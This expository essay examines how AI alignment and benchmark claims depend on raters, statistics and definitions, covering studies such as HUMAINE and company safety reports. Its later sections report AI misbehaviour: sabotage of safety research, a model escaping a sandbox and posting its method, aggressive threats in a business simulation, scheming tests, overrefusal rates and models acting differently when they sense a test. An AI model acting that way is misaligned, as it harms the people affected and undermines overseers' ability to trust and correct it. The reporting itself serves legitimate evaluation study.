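HUMAINE is a much larger study of how rankings change with the raters, covering 28 models and 22 demographic groups. For the study, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through their employer, Prolific, which finds participants for research. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three exchanges, the participant said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, or called it a tie.

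No participant could compare all 28 models, so Petrova and colleagues estimated the rankings with a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. This statistical method gives each AI model a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict which one a person will prefer. For models i and j, the predicted advantage of i is:

η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j)/√3

Here θ is a model's overall strength, and u is the sum of three adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnic group and politics. The probabilities are:

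- i wins: e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)
- tie: ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)
- j wins: e^−η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

A larger ν means more ties. The method estimates all the groups together, so the estimate for a group with little data draws on data from the others, which tends to make the groups look more alike. To get an overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues weight the adjustments by each group's share of the population in census data. The overall ranking therefore applies to one particular mixed pool, whose weights come from the census, whereas Ada and Ben would have to negotiate theirs.

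Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The researchers also measured how many places, up or down, each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.

Averages don't show which comparisons between models are robust. Americans aged 18 to 34 ranked Mistral's Magistral Medium first, above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while those aged 55 and over ranked Gemini first and Magistral fifth. So Gemini, the overall winner, didn't rank robustly above Magistral. The 95.6% confidence applies to the census-weighted pool, and a whole age group can still prefer another model.

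Age may not be the only reason for the shift. Participants chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have judged different kinds of conversation. A model that is good at the topics young people chose would rank higher among them even if everyone judged by the same standard.

The rankings also go out of date quickly. Prolific's *Product Updates* later reported that Gemini 3 Pro was leading HUMAINE's live leaderboard and that raters' age was still the largest source of disagreement.

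HUMAINE measures what people prefer, which is a proxy for alignment only under some definitions. It suits a definition of an aligned model as one whose answers its users like, which is close to what OpenAI's contractors measured for InstructGPT. It doesn't suit Ben's definition, because most participants were presumably not doctors, although health was the most common subject of conversation. It is even weaker evidence of alignment in Christiano's sense, which depends on what a model is trying to do. A preference between two models also can't show that either is aligned, since people can prefer the less bad of two unacceptable answers.

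Participants found "trust, ethics and safety", the quality closest to alignment, the hardest to judge. They called a tie on it in 65% of comparisons, against 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations may rarely bring out the differences. The second explanation would be more worrying for a hospital, because two chatbots can look equally safe until somebody asks about a dangerous dose. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities with specially designed scenarios.

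### Groups that agree with each other

Rankings don't always shift much between demographic groups. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates about British politics among 13 students and nine versions of AI systems. They then showed pairs of excerpts to 3,234 people, who said which speaker was more persuasive. In the resulting ranking, all nine AI debaters came above all 13 students.

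The researchers also ranked the debaters by a formal measure. The debates followed rules from argumentation theory for which replies are allowed and how to track each side's commitments. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing its own. A human came first on this measure, and humans took five of the top ten places.

With 22 debaters there are 231 pairs, and the study reports the share of pairs that any two rankings put in opposite orders. Converted into numbers of pairs, some of its results are:

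| Raters | Number of raters | Pairs reversed from the overall persuasiveness ranking | Pairs reversed from the formal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,234 | – | 88 |
| Left-leaning | 1,591 | 7 | 87 |
| Centre-leaning | 1,194 | 8 | 88 |
| Right-leaning | 447 | 25 | 69 |
| Women | 1,860 | 6 | 90 |
| Men | 1,365 | 11 | 81 |
| Over 70 | 58 | 51 | 93 |

In this study, the three political groups reversed the overall order on 7, 8 and 25 of the 231 pairs. Even if no two groups reversed the same pair, that is 40 pairs in total, so all three agreed with the overall order on at least 191 pairs, or 83%.

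The groups' rankings agree with the overall ranking partly because it includes each group's votes, and women alone cast more than half of all votes. The results for people over 70 rest on just 58 raters. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests and say the differences between groups need checking in larger samples. Individual raters often disagreed about the same pair of excerpts, so the stability applies to the groups' totals rather than to any one person's opinion.

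The contrast with HUMAINE comes partly from what the groups were comparing. Robinson and colleagues drew every group's excerpts from the same debates, while HUMAINE's participants wrote their own prompts. The debaters also ranged from inexperienced students to fluent AI systems, and changing the raters is less likely to reverse a ranking when the differences in quality are large.

Yet although the demographic groups agreed with each other, none was close to the formal measure. Each group in the table ranked at least 69 pairs in the opposite order from it. A comparison can thus be robust across political leanings and still fail once the set includes a different kind of evaluator. If users of every age and party preferred M to N, the hospital still wouldn't know whether doctors did.

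Each AI debater's own output determined whether it had conceded, so a system that rarely conceded could do well in the formal ranking without arguing better. The public's disagreement with that ranking therefore doesn't show that the public was wrong. The formal measure is one more evaluator, and Ada could question its authority just as she questions the doctors'.

### Lotteries over models

When groups have opposed preferences, a hospital can also choose several models and divide its patients among them. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out how to do this from head-to-head votes. They start from the maximal lottery, an older idea in voting theory, which gives each model a probability. A model drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival.

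Such a lottery always exists, even when the majority preferences form a cycle. In one of the paper's examples, English speakers prefer, in 80% of comparisons, Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 1 to Model 3. Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that they prefer Model 3 to Model 1, also in 80% of comparisons. The English speakers' lottery always picks Model 1, and the Spanish speakers' lottery gives each model one chance in three.

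The Spanish speakers have no best model. Smaller majorities than theirs can form a cycle even when each voter's own preferences are consistent. Robust comparisons based on such votes can also form cycles. They form a partial order only when each pool's ranking has no cycles, as when models are ranked by approval rate. HUMAINE's statistical method guarantees such a ranking by giving each model a single strength within each group, but Khalaf and colleagues object that this hides cycles that occur.

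Maximal lotteries have their own weakness, because a small change in the mix of raters can change them completely. If 51% of the votes in the example come from English speakers, the lottery for the combined votes always picks Model 1. At 49%, it picks Model 1 and Model 3 about half the time each.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which make the worst result for any group as good as possible. Approval rates don't show how often people would choose M over N, so suppose the hospital asks both panels to compare the two directly. Users prefer M in 60% of comparisons, and doctors prefer N in 70%. With equal weights, N wins 55% of the votes, so the ordinary maximal lottery always picks N. A robust lottery that protects both panels picks M one-third of the time and N two-thirds of the time.

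| Choice | Win rate with users against M | Win rate with doctors against N |
|---|---|---|
| Always N | 40% | 50% |
| Always M | 50% | 30% |
| M one time in three, N two times in three | 43.3% | 43.3% |

A model compared with itself counts as winning half the time. The lottery improves the users' result but worsens the doctors', and no other split gives the worse-off panel more than 43.3%.

Khalaf and colleagues tried this on 37,109 votes, grouped by language, from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own questions. The ordinary lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its choices over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, more protection raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it for the best-served. Some of the differences between languages rest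 on very little data. The pair of models with the most disagreement had only 86 comparisons, including five in Chinese.

Robust lotteries respect unanimity. If every group prefers one model to all the others, the lottery always picks it. If one model does better than another against every opponent in every group, the lottery never picks the worse one. But the method gives up several things:

- It produces a set of models with probabilities instead of a full ranking.
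- It lowers the win rate for the groups that the most popular model serves best.
- It can't guarantee any group more than a 50% win rate, because the rival might be the lottery itself.
- It loses a property called population consistency. If the same ordinary lottery is best for two populations, it remains best when they merge, but a robust lottery may not.

The method also protects only the groups somebody has recorded. LMArena's visitors are anonymous, so Khalaf and colleagues grouped them by the language of their questions, the only identifier in the data. If the hospital pooled its ratings without recording which raters were doctors, the lottery couldn't protect the doctors' view.

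Dividing patients between models may be a fair compromise when the raters differ over a chatbot's tone or the length of its answers, but it is much harder to defend when they differ over doses. A third of the patients would get advice from M, whose answers the doctors rejected 39% of the time, and sending other patients to N would not protect a patient who got a dangerous answer from M.

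## What a benchmark score asserts and how it can be false

A hospital comparing chatbots often sees one figure for each, such as "N: 79%". Such a figure can leave out as much as the word "aligned" does, though it looks more exact. Ada and Ben know that N's 79% came from doctors, but a buyer who finds it on a leaderboard may not.

### The claim behind "79%"

Suppose the hospital kept good records. The full claim might then read:

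> In March, without web access, N answered 100 questions that the developer and the hospital had agreed on. Three of the hospital's doctors read each answer and were told to accept it if a patient could safely act on it. N had 79 answers accepted by at least two of the three doctors, and the pass mark was 75.

Changing any part of this can change the result. For example, the same votes can give different scores depending on how they are combined. Say all three doctors accepted 60 of the 100 answers, exactly two accepted 19, only one accepted 12, and none accepted the other 9. If an answer counts as acceptable only when all three doctors accept it, N scores 60% and fails. If one doctor is enough, N scores 91%, and averaging all 300 votes gives about 77%.

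When an AI system does the judging, the claim must also name the judge's version. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared older and newer versions of AI essay graders in five cases and found that severity shifted in all five, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. When a score is a win rate against a comparison model, or anchor, the claim must name the anchor too. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tried 22 anchors in more than 850,000 comparisons and found that a bad choice lowered the correlation with human rankings by up to 0.30.

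In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) makes such conditions part of every result. Duffey's method simulates many possible futures and counts how often a system's rule for choosing actions leads to an unacceptable outcome. Each result holds only for the simulated scenarios, the modelled tools and human checks, the assumed values and the chosen risk limits. Duffey treats all evaluators, human or automated, as fallible and describes the risk limits as institutional decisions, not objective truths.

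In one of Duffey's simulations, conditions have a 2% chance of turning bad at each of 20 steps, and once bad, they stay bad. A bold rule and a cautious rule have similar average scores (8.75 and 8.87), but the bold rule ends at or below an agreed floor in 7.8% of runs, compared with 2.0% for the cautious rule. An institution that tolerates a 5% risk of that outcome would admit only the cautious rule, while one that tolerates 10% could admit both.

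Duffey says that when the scenarios or evaluators are poorly specified, readers should treat the results as "bounds under stated assumptions". That seems too generous, because unrealistic scenarios can understate a risk as easily as overstate it. The hospital can use the stated conditions to see what needs checking, but someone still has to check it.

### Luck in the sample

If "N is aligned for the doctors" is only about those 100 answers, it is true as long as the hospital counted correctly. But patients will ask other questions. As a claim about all the answers N would give to questions of this kind, it could be false even if the count is right, because N may have done better on the sample than it would overall.

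The familiar way to measure this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the approval rate in the sample and n is the number of independent answers. For 79 acceptances out of 100, the interval runs from about 71% to 87%. If the hospital drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. This interval includes values below 75%, so the doctors' true approval rate for N could be too low to pass even though nobody made a mistake.

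The formula works badly for small tests, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns, and worst when the rate is near 0 or 100%. Suppose the doctors find no fatal advice in 100 answers. The formula then gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if fatal advice were impossible. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses an interval devised by the statistician Edwin Wilson instead:

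[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For no fatal answers out of 100, Wilson's interval runs from 0 to 3.7%, so the true rate could still be more than 1 in 30. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for pass-or-fail data. If each panel in the health example judged 100 independent answers per model, the intervals are:

| Model | Evaluator | Approval rate | Wilson interval | Compared with 75% |
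|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Users | 84% | 76–90% | Above |
| M | Doctors | 61% | 51–70% | Below |
| N | Users | 78% | 69–85% | Unclear |
| N | Doctors | 79% | 70–86% | Unclear |
| K | Users | 70% | 60–78% | Unclear |
| K | Doctors | 55% | 45–64% | Below |

Ada and Ben argue about M, but M has the clearest results, passing with one panel and failing with the other. They agree that N is aligned, but the evidence for that is weak with both panels. The doctors would have to accept answers at the same 79% rate in a sample of about 450 for the whole interval around that figure to lie above the pass mark.

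These calculations also assume that the answers are independent. If the test asks ten versions of each of ten questions, a model that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for such clusters can more than triple the standard error, which is the square-root term in the first formula. If the standard error doubled, N's 100 answers would give the same precision as 25 independent ones, and the simple interval would widen to 63–95%.

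### The wrong raters or the wrong questions

A larger sample reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't help if the hospital samples the wrong people. Suppose the raters were all heart specialists who volunteered because they like chatbots. N might be aligned for them but not for doctors in general.

*L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems for language teaching, shows one way to check. Practitioners rated how realistic its tasks were and whether its marking criteria were adequate. Differences in how harshly individuals rated accounted for 27–33% of the variation in ratings, but differences between regions, recruitment channels and levels of experience were negligible. The result for experience is weak because 189 raters had more than ten years' experience and only eight had two to five.

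The test questions can be unrepresentative too. Suppose the doctors accept 90% of N's answers about minor ailments but only 50% of its answers about medicines. N scores 79% if medicines make up 27.5% of the test. In a hospital where half the questions concern medicines, the same doctors would accept 70% of N's answers, and N would fail.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee et al., 2026) reports a similar problem in 135,634 votes on 53 models from the LMArena website. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were just greetings such as "hi there", yet visitors still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models ranked in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. The overall ranking could mislead a company that wants a model for that work, even if every vote was sincere.

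Their mathematics data also show that a score can support one claim but not another. Two AI graders agreed on which answers were correct in 2,143 comparisons. When one answer was right and the other wrong, visitors chose the right one only 74% of the time, making mistakes on things like taxes and discount rates. A vote for the wrong answer is still good evidence of what the visitor preferred, but it is bad evidence that the model can calculate a tax.

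A developer can also tune a model to the test. If N's developer trained it on the agreed questions and on answers the doctors had approved, the 79% might be accurate for the test but far too high for patients. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, recommend testing a model with data like those it will process in practice. They also suggest shadowing studies, in which people evaluate a system's outputs without acting on them. The hospital could run N in the background for a month and ask the doctors to rate its answers to real questions that the developer hasn't seen.

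### Political questions on a leaderboard

Mathematics questions have correct answers, so we can check whether a voter made a mistake. Jung and colleagues also looked at prompts where reasonable people disagree, such as "Which country is right: Israel or Palestine?" They used three AI models to search 2,895 items on history and geopolitics and found 1,158 politically or historically contested prompts. Of the 2,316 responses to these prompts, 139 took a particular position and 22 were refusals. Most of the others presented several viewpoints.

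Visitors chose a winner in 81 comparisons between a response that took a position and one that didn't. They chose the response that took a position 54% of the time, with a 95% interval of 44–65%. Jung and colleagues had expected visitors to favour the balanced responses. The data don't support that expectation, but the interval is too wide to show that visitors had no preference.

Even the label "balanced" depends on who applies it. Three people independently labelled 278 of the responses, and their agreement was only 0.576 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between the people's majority verdict and the AI models' majority verdict was higher, at 0.726.

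Jung and colleagues worry that a leaderboard may reward models whose answers match the politics of its largest group of voters. One model, Kimi K2, fell 16 places when they counted only contested prompts. But LMArena doesn't record its visitors' politics, so the votes alone don't reveal whether people preferred answers they agreed with. Researchers would have to ask voters about their views to test this, as HUMAINE did. Until then, "Kimi K2 ranks lower on contested questions" is a claim about the people who happened to vote, based on a small sample.

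### Comparing scores from different evaluators

The hospital may want to compare N's score from its own doctors with a score that doctors elsewhere gave another model. To do so, it needs a way to separate the models' effect on the scores from the raters' effect. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises the common assumption that ratings measure a model's quality directly, because ratings also depend on the raters' habits and the questions' difficulty.

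Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separate these influences with a method named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For a choice between accepting and rejecting an answer, a simple version is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ − α

Here p is the probability that a rater accepts the answer, θ is the quality of the model's answers, δ is the difficulty of the question and α is the rater's severity. The full method adds a term for the steps on a longer rating scale.

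To estimate the raters' severity, researchers need something both groups share. Suppose doctors at a second hospital accept 72% of the answers from another model, R. Both hospitals' doctors then rate the same 50 answers. The first group accepts 40 and the second accepts 35, so the odds of acceptance are 4 to 1 in the first group and 7 to 3 in the second, a ratio of 12/7. Multiplying R's odds by 12/7 raises its acceptance rate from 72% to about 81.5%, above N's 79%. The correction is uncertain, because a difference of five answers could be due to chance.

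Overlapping raters can also provide this link. If several doctors rate both N and R, their ratings help show how much of the gap comes from the models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a third kind of link, in which the same AI models answer different sets of questions, which lets researchers put the questions on one scale of difficulty.

Such links can help a great deal when severity is the main problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 AI judges had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Calibrating them with 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. The judges still disagreed about particular essays, and asking a judge to grade the same essay repeatedly made its score more stable but no more accurate.

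Correcting for severity works only if the groups otherwise use the test in the same way. The items must measure the same thing in each group, a requirement called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies it to humans and AI models taking a personality test, but it also matters for rater pools. Suppose raters must answer the question "Is this answer safe?" If doctors respond to the dose and users to the reassuring tone, their "yes" votes measure different things, and correcting for severity won't make them comparable.

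Invariance can also hold in part. A common statistical model treats a rating as a baseline, plus the quality being measured times a loading, plus noise, where the loading is how strongly the rating responds to that quality. Metric invariance, a weaker form, requires only the loadings to match. If doctors start from a lower baseline but respond to quality as strongly as users do, the hospital can compare the gaps between models across panels, but not the scores themselves.

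Sachdeva and Boudol show that two scales can correlate highly even when invariance fails. They had nine AI models rate social media comments on a hate speech survey that researchers had developed with human raters. The AI and human scales ranked the comments in nearly the same order (correlation 0.916). But the AI models had a much higher threshold than people for saying that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. Less severe items, such as disrespect and insult, were spaced similarly on both scales. A single correction for severity would therefore be wrong for some items.

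Severity alone doesn't explain the gap between the users and the doctors in the health example either. On Rasch's scale, if the questions are equally difficult, the gap is 1.21 for M, 0.65 for K and −0.06 for N.

What the hospital can conclude depends on which links are missing:

- If the panels rated different answers and had no raters in common, each score supports a claim about its own panel only.
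- If the panels rated the same answers but the items may mean different things to them, the hospital can report that their verdicts differ. It can also rely on robust comparisons, such as M over K.
- If the panels differ only in severity, the hospital can correct for it, provided they have rated enough of the same answers.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, which both companies have since replaced. OpenAI (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, including the reasoning model o3. It warned that the comparisons were inexact, partly because each company knew its own models better.

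The models differed most clearly in how often they refused to answer. On factual questions with web browsing off, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. On a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models but also made more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

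Invented numbers show why this pattern produces no obvious winner. One model answers all 100 questions, and another refuses 70 of them:

| | Always answers | Often refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Refused | 0 | 70 |
| Accuracy when answering | 50% | 50% |

The first column is close to o3's results in OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, which gives 49% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate on SimpleQA. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses c points, the first model scores 50(1 − c) and the second 15(1 − c). The first scores higher if c is below one, and the second if c is above one. c might be zero for a pub quiz, but it should be far above one for advice about doses. According to iAfrica, OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba thought the right balance lay between the two companies' models.

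Whether a model "refuses more" also depends on the prompts. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's half of the exercise, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reports that o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4% in extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. The two results are compatible, because declining to guess a person's birthday is different from declining a legitimate task.

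Some of OpenAI's scores were wrong even by its own standard. In one test, an automatic grader scored models' responses to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. In one prompt, a landlord wanted to hide his prejudice against families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and told him to apply them to everyone, and the grader marked this as a failure. After checking many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. So the claim that Opus 4's answer failed by OpenAI's standard is false, even though it specifies whose standard is being used.

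In another test, the grader followed the rule correctly but the rule rewarded the wrong behaviour. The models had instructions to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model failed the test because it dropped the poetry and gave direct advice, which OpenAI considered the right result for safety.

The choice of scenarios also affected the comparison. OpenAI's testers had found many of the prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude. This may have made the tests easier for Claude, which could have different weaknesses. OpenAI also measured scheming, which includes lying and deliberately underperforming, by running 13 scenarios 100 times each. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models, although it had developed nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning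 models. Running each scenario 100 times gives a precise rate for that scenario, but 13 scenarios are a small sample of the situations in which a model might deceive somebody. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote in its report that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

Anthropic's tests may have favoured Claude, because Claude models did much of the scoring and some of the test software may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. But o3 still scored as better aligned than Opus 4 on most of Anthropic's measures, so any such bias wasn't strong enough to reverse that result. In the same tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse. Bias could have exaggerated that gap, which a grader from neither company could check by rescoring the same transcripts.

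## Safety claims in company reports and in law

Most people who hear that an AI system is aligned hear it from its developer. Suppose Ada's company puts "M is aligned" on a website for patients, and Ben complains that the doctors rejected 39% of M's answers. The company could reply that it had asked the users and that its claim was true for them. That may be a fair account of what the company meant, but it is a weaker defence if patients reasonably understood the sentence differently, or if the claim was about physical danger.

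### "The best-aligned model"

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) calls the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin" and says this is true "on essentially every dimension we can measure".

This claim is narrower than "Mythos Preview is aligned" because it compares the model only with Anthropic's earlier releases, and only on things Anthropic can measure. A model could be the best of a series and still fall short of what its users need. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the model "appears to be" the best-aligned so far. The system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, uses the shorter phrase "our best-aligned model, Mythos Preview".

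Anthropic also believed that Mythos Preview probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any model it had released before. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. A model can be the best-aligned and still pose the most risk. In a hypothetical example, an older model does something reckless in 4 of every 100,000 tasks, and people give it a million tasks, so it does 40 reckless things. A newer model does so half as often, but people trust it with five million tasks, so it does 100. Its mistakes may also do more damage because it is more capable. "Best-aligned" describes how often the model misbehaves, so someone who reads it as "safest" has misunderstood it.

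The main evidence came from an automated audit. Anthropic wrote about 1,150 scenarios, such as attempts to misuse the model or chances for it to deceive somebody. In each one, an AI investigator played the user and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and an AI judge scored the results on several dozen measures. Anthropic ran every scenario twice on each model under test, for about 2,300 sessions per model. Claude Opus 4.6 with fewer safeguards than usual was both investigator and judge in one set of runs, and Mythos Preview itself took both roles in the other.

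Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview was lenient when grading itself. The two judges' results never conflicted to the point where one showed Mythos Preview to be significantly better than an older model on a measure and the other showed it to be significantly worse, so the comparison was fairly robust. But both judges were Claude models and could share blind spots. Anthropic also used Petri, its public testing tool, to compare an earlier version of Mythos Preview with other companies' models, using judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That version scored at or near the top on measures of safety and healthy engagement with users, though the tests covered only 362 investigations per model.

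Other evaluators reported less favourable results. One outside group started the model partway through a task in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had an earlier version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending-machine business against the two older models. It was substantially more aggressive than either, and once threatened to cut off a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

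These exceptions don't refute a claim about "essentially" every dimension, particularly since Anthropic reported them itself. The sabotage test is also artificial, because the model would rarely be partway through sabotage it hadn't started. But a laboratory that wanted an AI to do safety research could reasonably give this test more weight than all the measures of warmth and humour. Deciding which model is best-aligned overall requires weighting the dimensions, and readers may weight them differently from Anthropic.

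The tests also missed some of the worst behaviour. In one incident, a researcher's simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic says its automated audit had trouble imitating the long sessions on networked computers where such problems arose, and that a special 24-hour review before internal use also missed the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the session as a possible test, and found them in about 29% of transcripts from the main audit. A model that behaves better when it does this could get a good score from any judge. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had raised a similar concern about Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6.

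### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the grounds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes beyond comparing models and argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low as of July. The first of the argument's eight numbered claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. The third is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment pervading the models' behaviour, and the fifth is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

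Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

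Two people who agree that a risk is low may expect very different things from the next model. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, inclined to do so, and able to get past the safeguards. The risk is the product of the three probabilities, if each is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. The figures below are invented.

| | Reviewer who trusts the alignment training | Reviewer who trusts the limits on ability |
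|---|---|---|
| Model is capable | 50% | 0.5% |
| Model is inclined | 1% | 20% |
| Safeguards fail | 10% | 50% |
| Risk now | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk once a model is certainly capable | 0.1% | 10% |

Both reviewers put the current risk at 1 in 2,000. If a model were certainly capable, the first reviewer's estimate would double and the second's would rise 200-fold. If METR is right about why the risk was low in July, the conclusion is little evidence about the risk from later, more capable models.

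Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions during the publication process. An outside evaluator who depends on the company for evidence can still miss whatever the company itself has missed.

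METR had more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Both organisations were applying Anthropic's threshold, so they disagreed about whether the models had crossed it rather than who should set it, and a company can be wrong about whether it has met a standard it chose.

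### What a panel cannot make true

Saying that a claim was "true for our evaluator" works best when the claim is about approval, as Ada's is. But a claim that M won't cause a mass poisoning is about what will happen to people, so it is false if M causes one, even if every panel approved every answer.

"The risk is low" combines a prediction with a standard. It can be written as:

p < t

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe over some period and t is the highest probability that counts as low. Suppose a company and a regulator both estimate p at 0.5% a year. If the company sets t at 1% and the regulator sets it at 0.1%, they can disagree about whether the risk is low while agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. A contextualist could say that each is right by its own threshold. The company and the regulator still have to decide which threshold should govern the model's release, just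 as Ada and Ben had to decide whose approval should count.

If instead the company estimates p at 0.5% and the regulator at 3%, relativizing the claim to each evaluator doesn't resolve the disagreement. Probabilities depend on evidence, so each side may have estimated sensibly from what it knew. But if the regulator has seen incident records that the company's staff haven't, the staff have a reason to change their estimate, which they wouldn't have if the two sides merely differed in taste. "The risk is low according to us" is true as long as the company sincerely believes the risk is low, but nobody else can rely on that statement without asking what the belief is based on.

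The threshold also raises a moral problem, because the people in danger may not have chosen it. A company that accepts a 1% risk of a catastrophe accepts it for everybody, including people who have never used its products. Outsiders therefore have a claim to help set t, though this doesn't determine what t should be.

A test in July 2026 shows how evaluators' scores can leave such people out. Anthropic had reported that its model Mythos 5 behaved slightly less well than Mythos Preview but showed more aligned behaviour than other developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute then asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways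 that affected real people and organisations.

The incident doesn't refute the comparison, because other companies' models might have done the same or worse under those conditions. But telling those people that Mythos 5 had scored well with its evaluators wouldn't address their complaint, because it wasn't about a score and nobody had asked them to judge the model.

Companies seldom say what would show a safety claim to be false. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that they don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. It adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in May of Anthropic's February report on automated research, which METR thought did not adequately support a conclusion of "very low" risk. "Very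 low" might mean one in a thousand or one in a million. Unless a company gives a figure or describes what it would expect to see if the risk were higher, it can keep calling the risk "very low" whatever evidence emerges.

### The reasonable consumer

When people argue over what an advertisement means, a court or regulator can't wait for philosophers to agree on a theory. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three conditions. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if:

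- it is likely to mislead consumers
- the consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do

The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. It has since restated the same test in a policy on advertisements that look like other kinds of content.

The second condition makes a reasonable consumer the judge of what the advertisement means, but not of the product. The FTC asks how such a consumer would understand the claim, then checks whether it is true in that sense. Companies aren't responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC quotes an earlier decision in which it said that a bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even if a few people believe it all comes from Denmark. But an interpretation can be reasonable without being the most common one. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding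 that Firestone had deceived buyers with advertisements for "The Safe Tire", although surveys suggested that only about 10 to 15% of them had taken the claim to be absolute.

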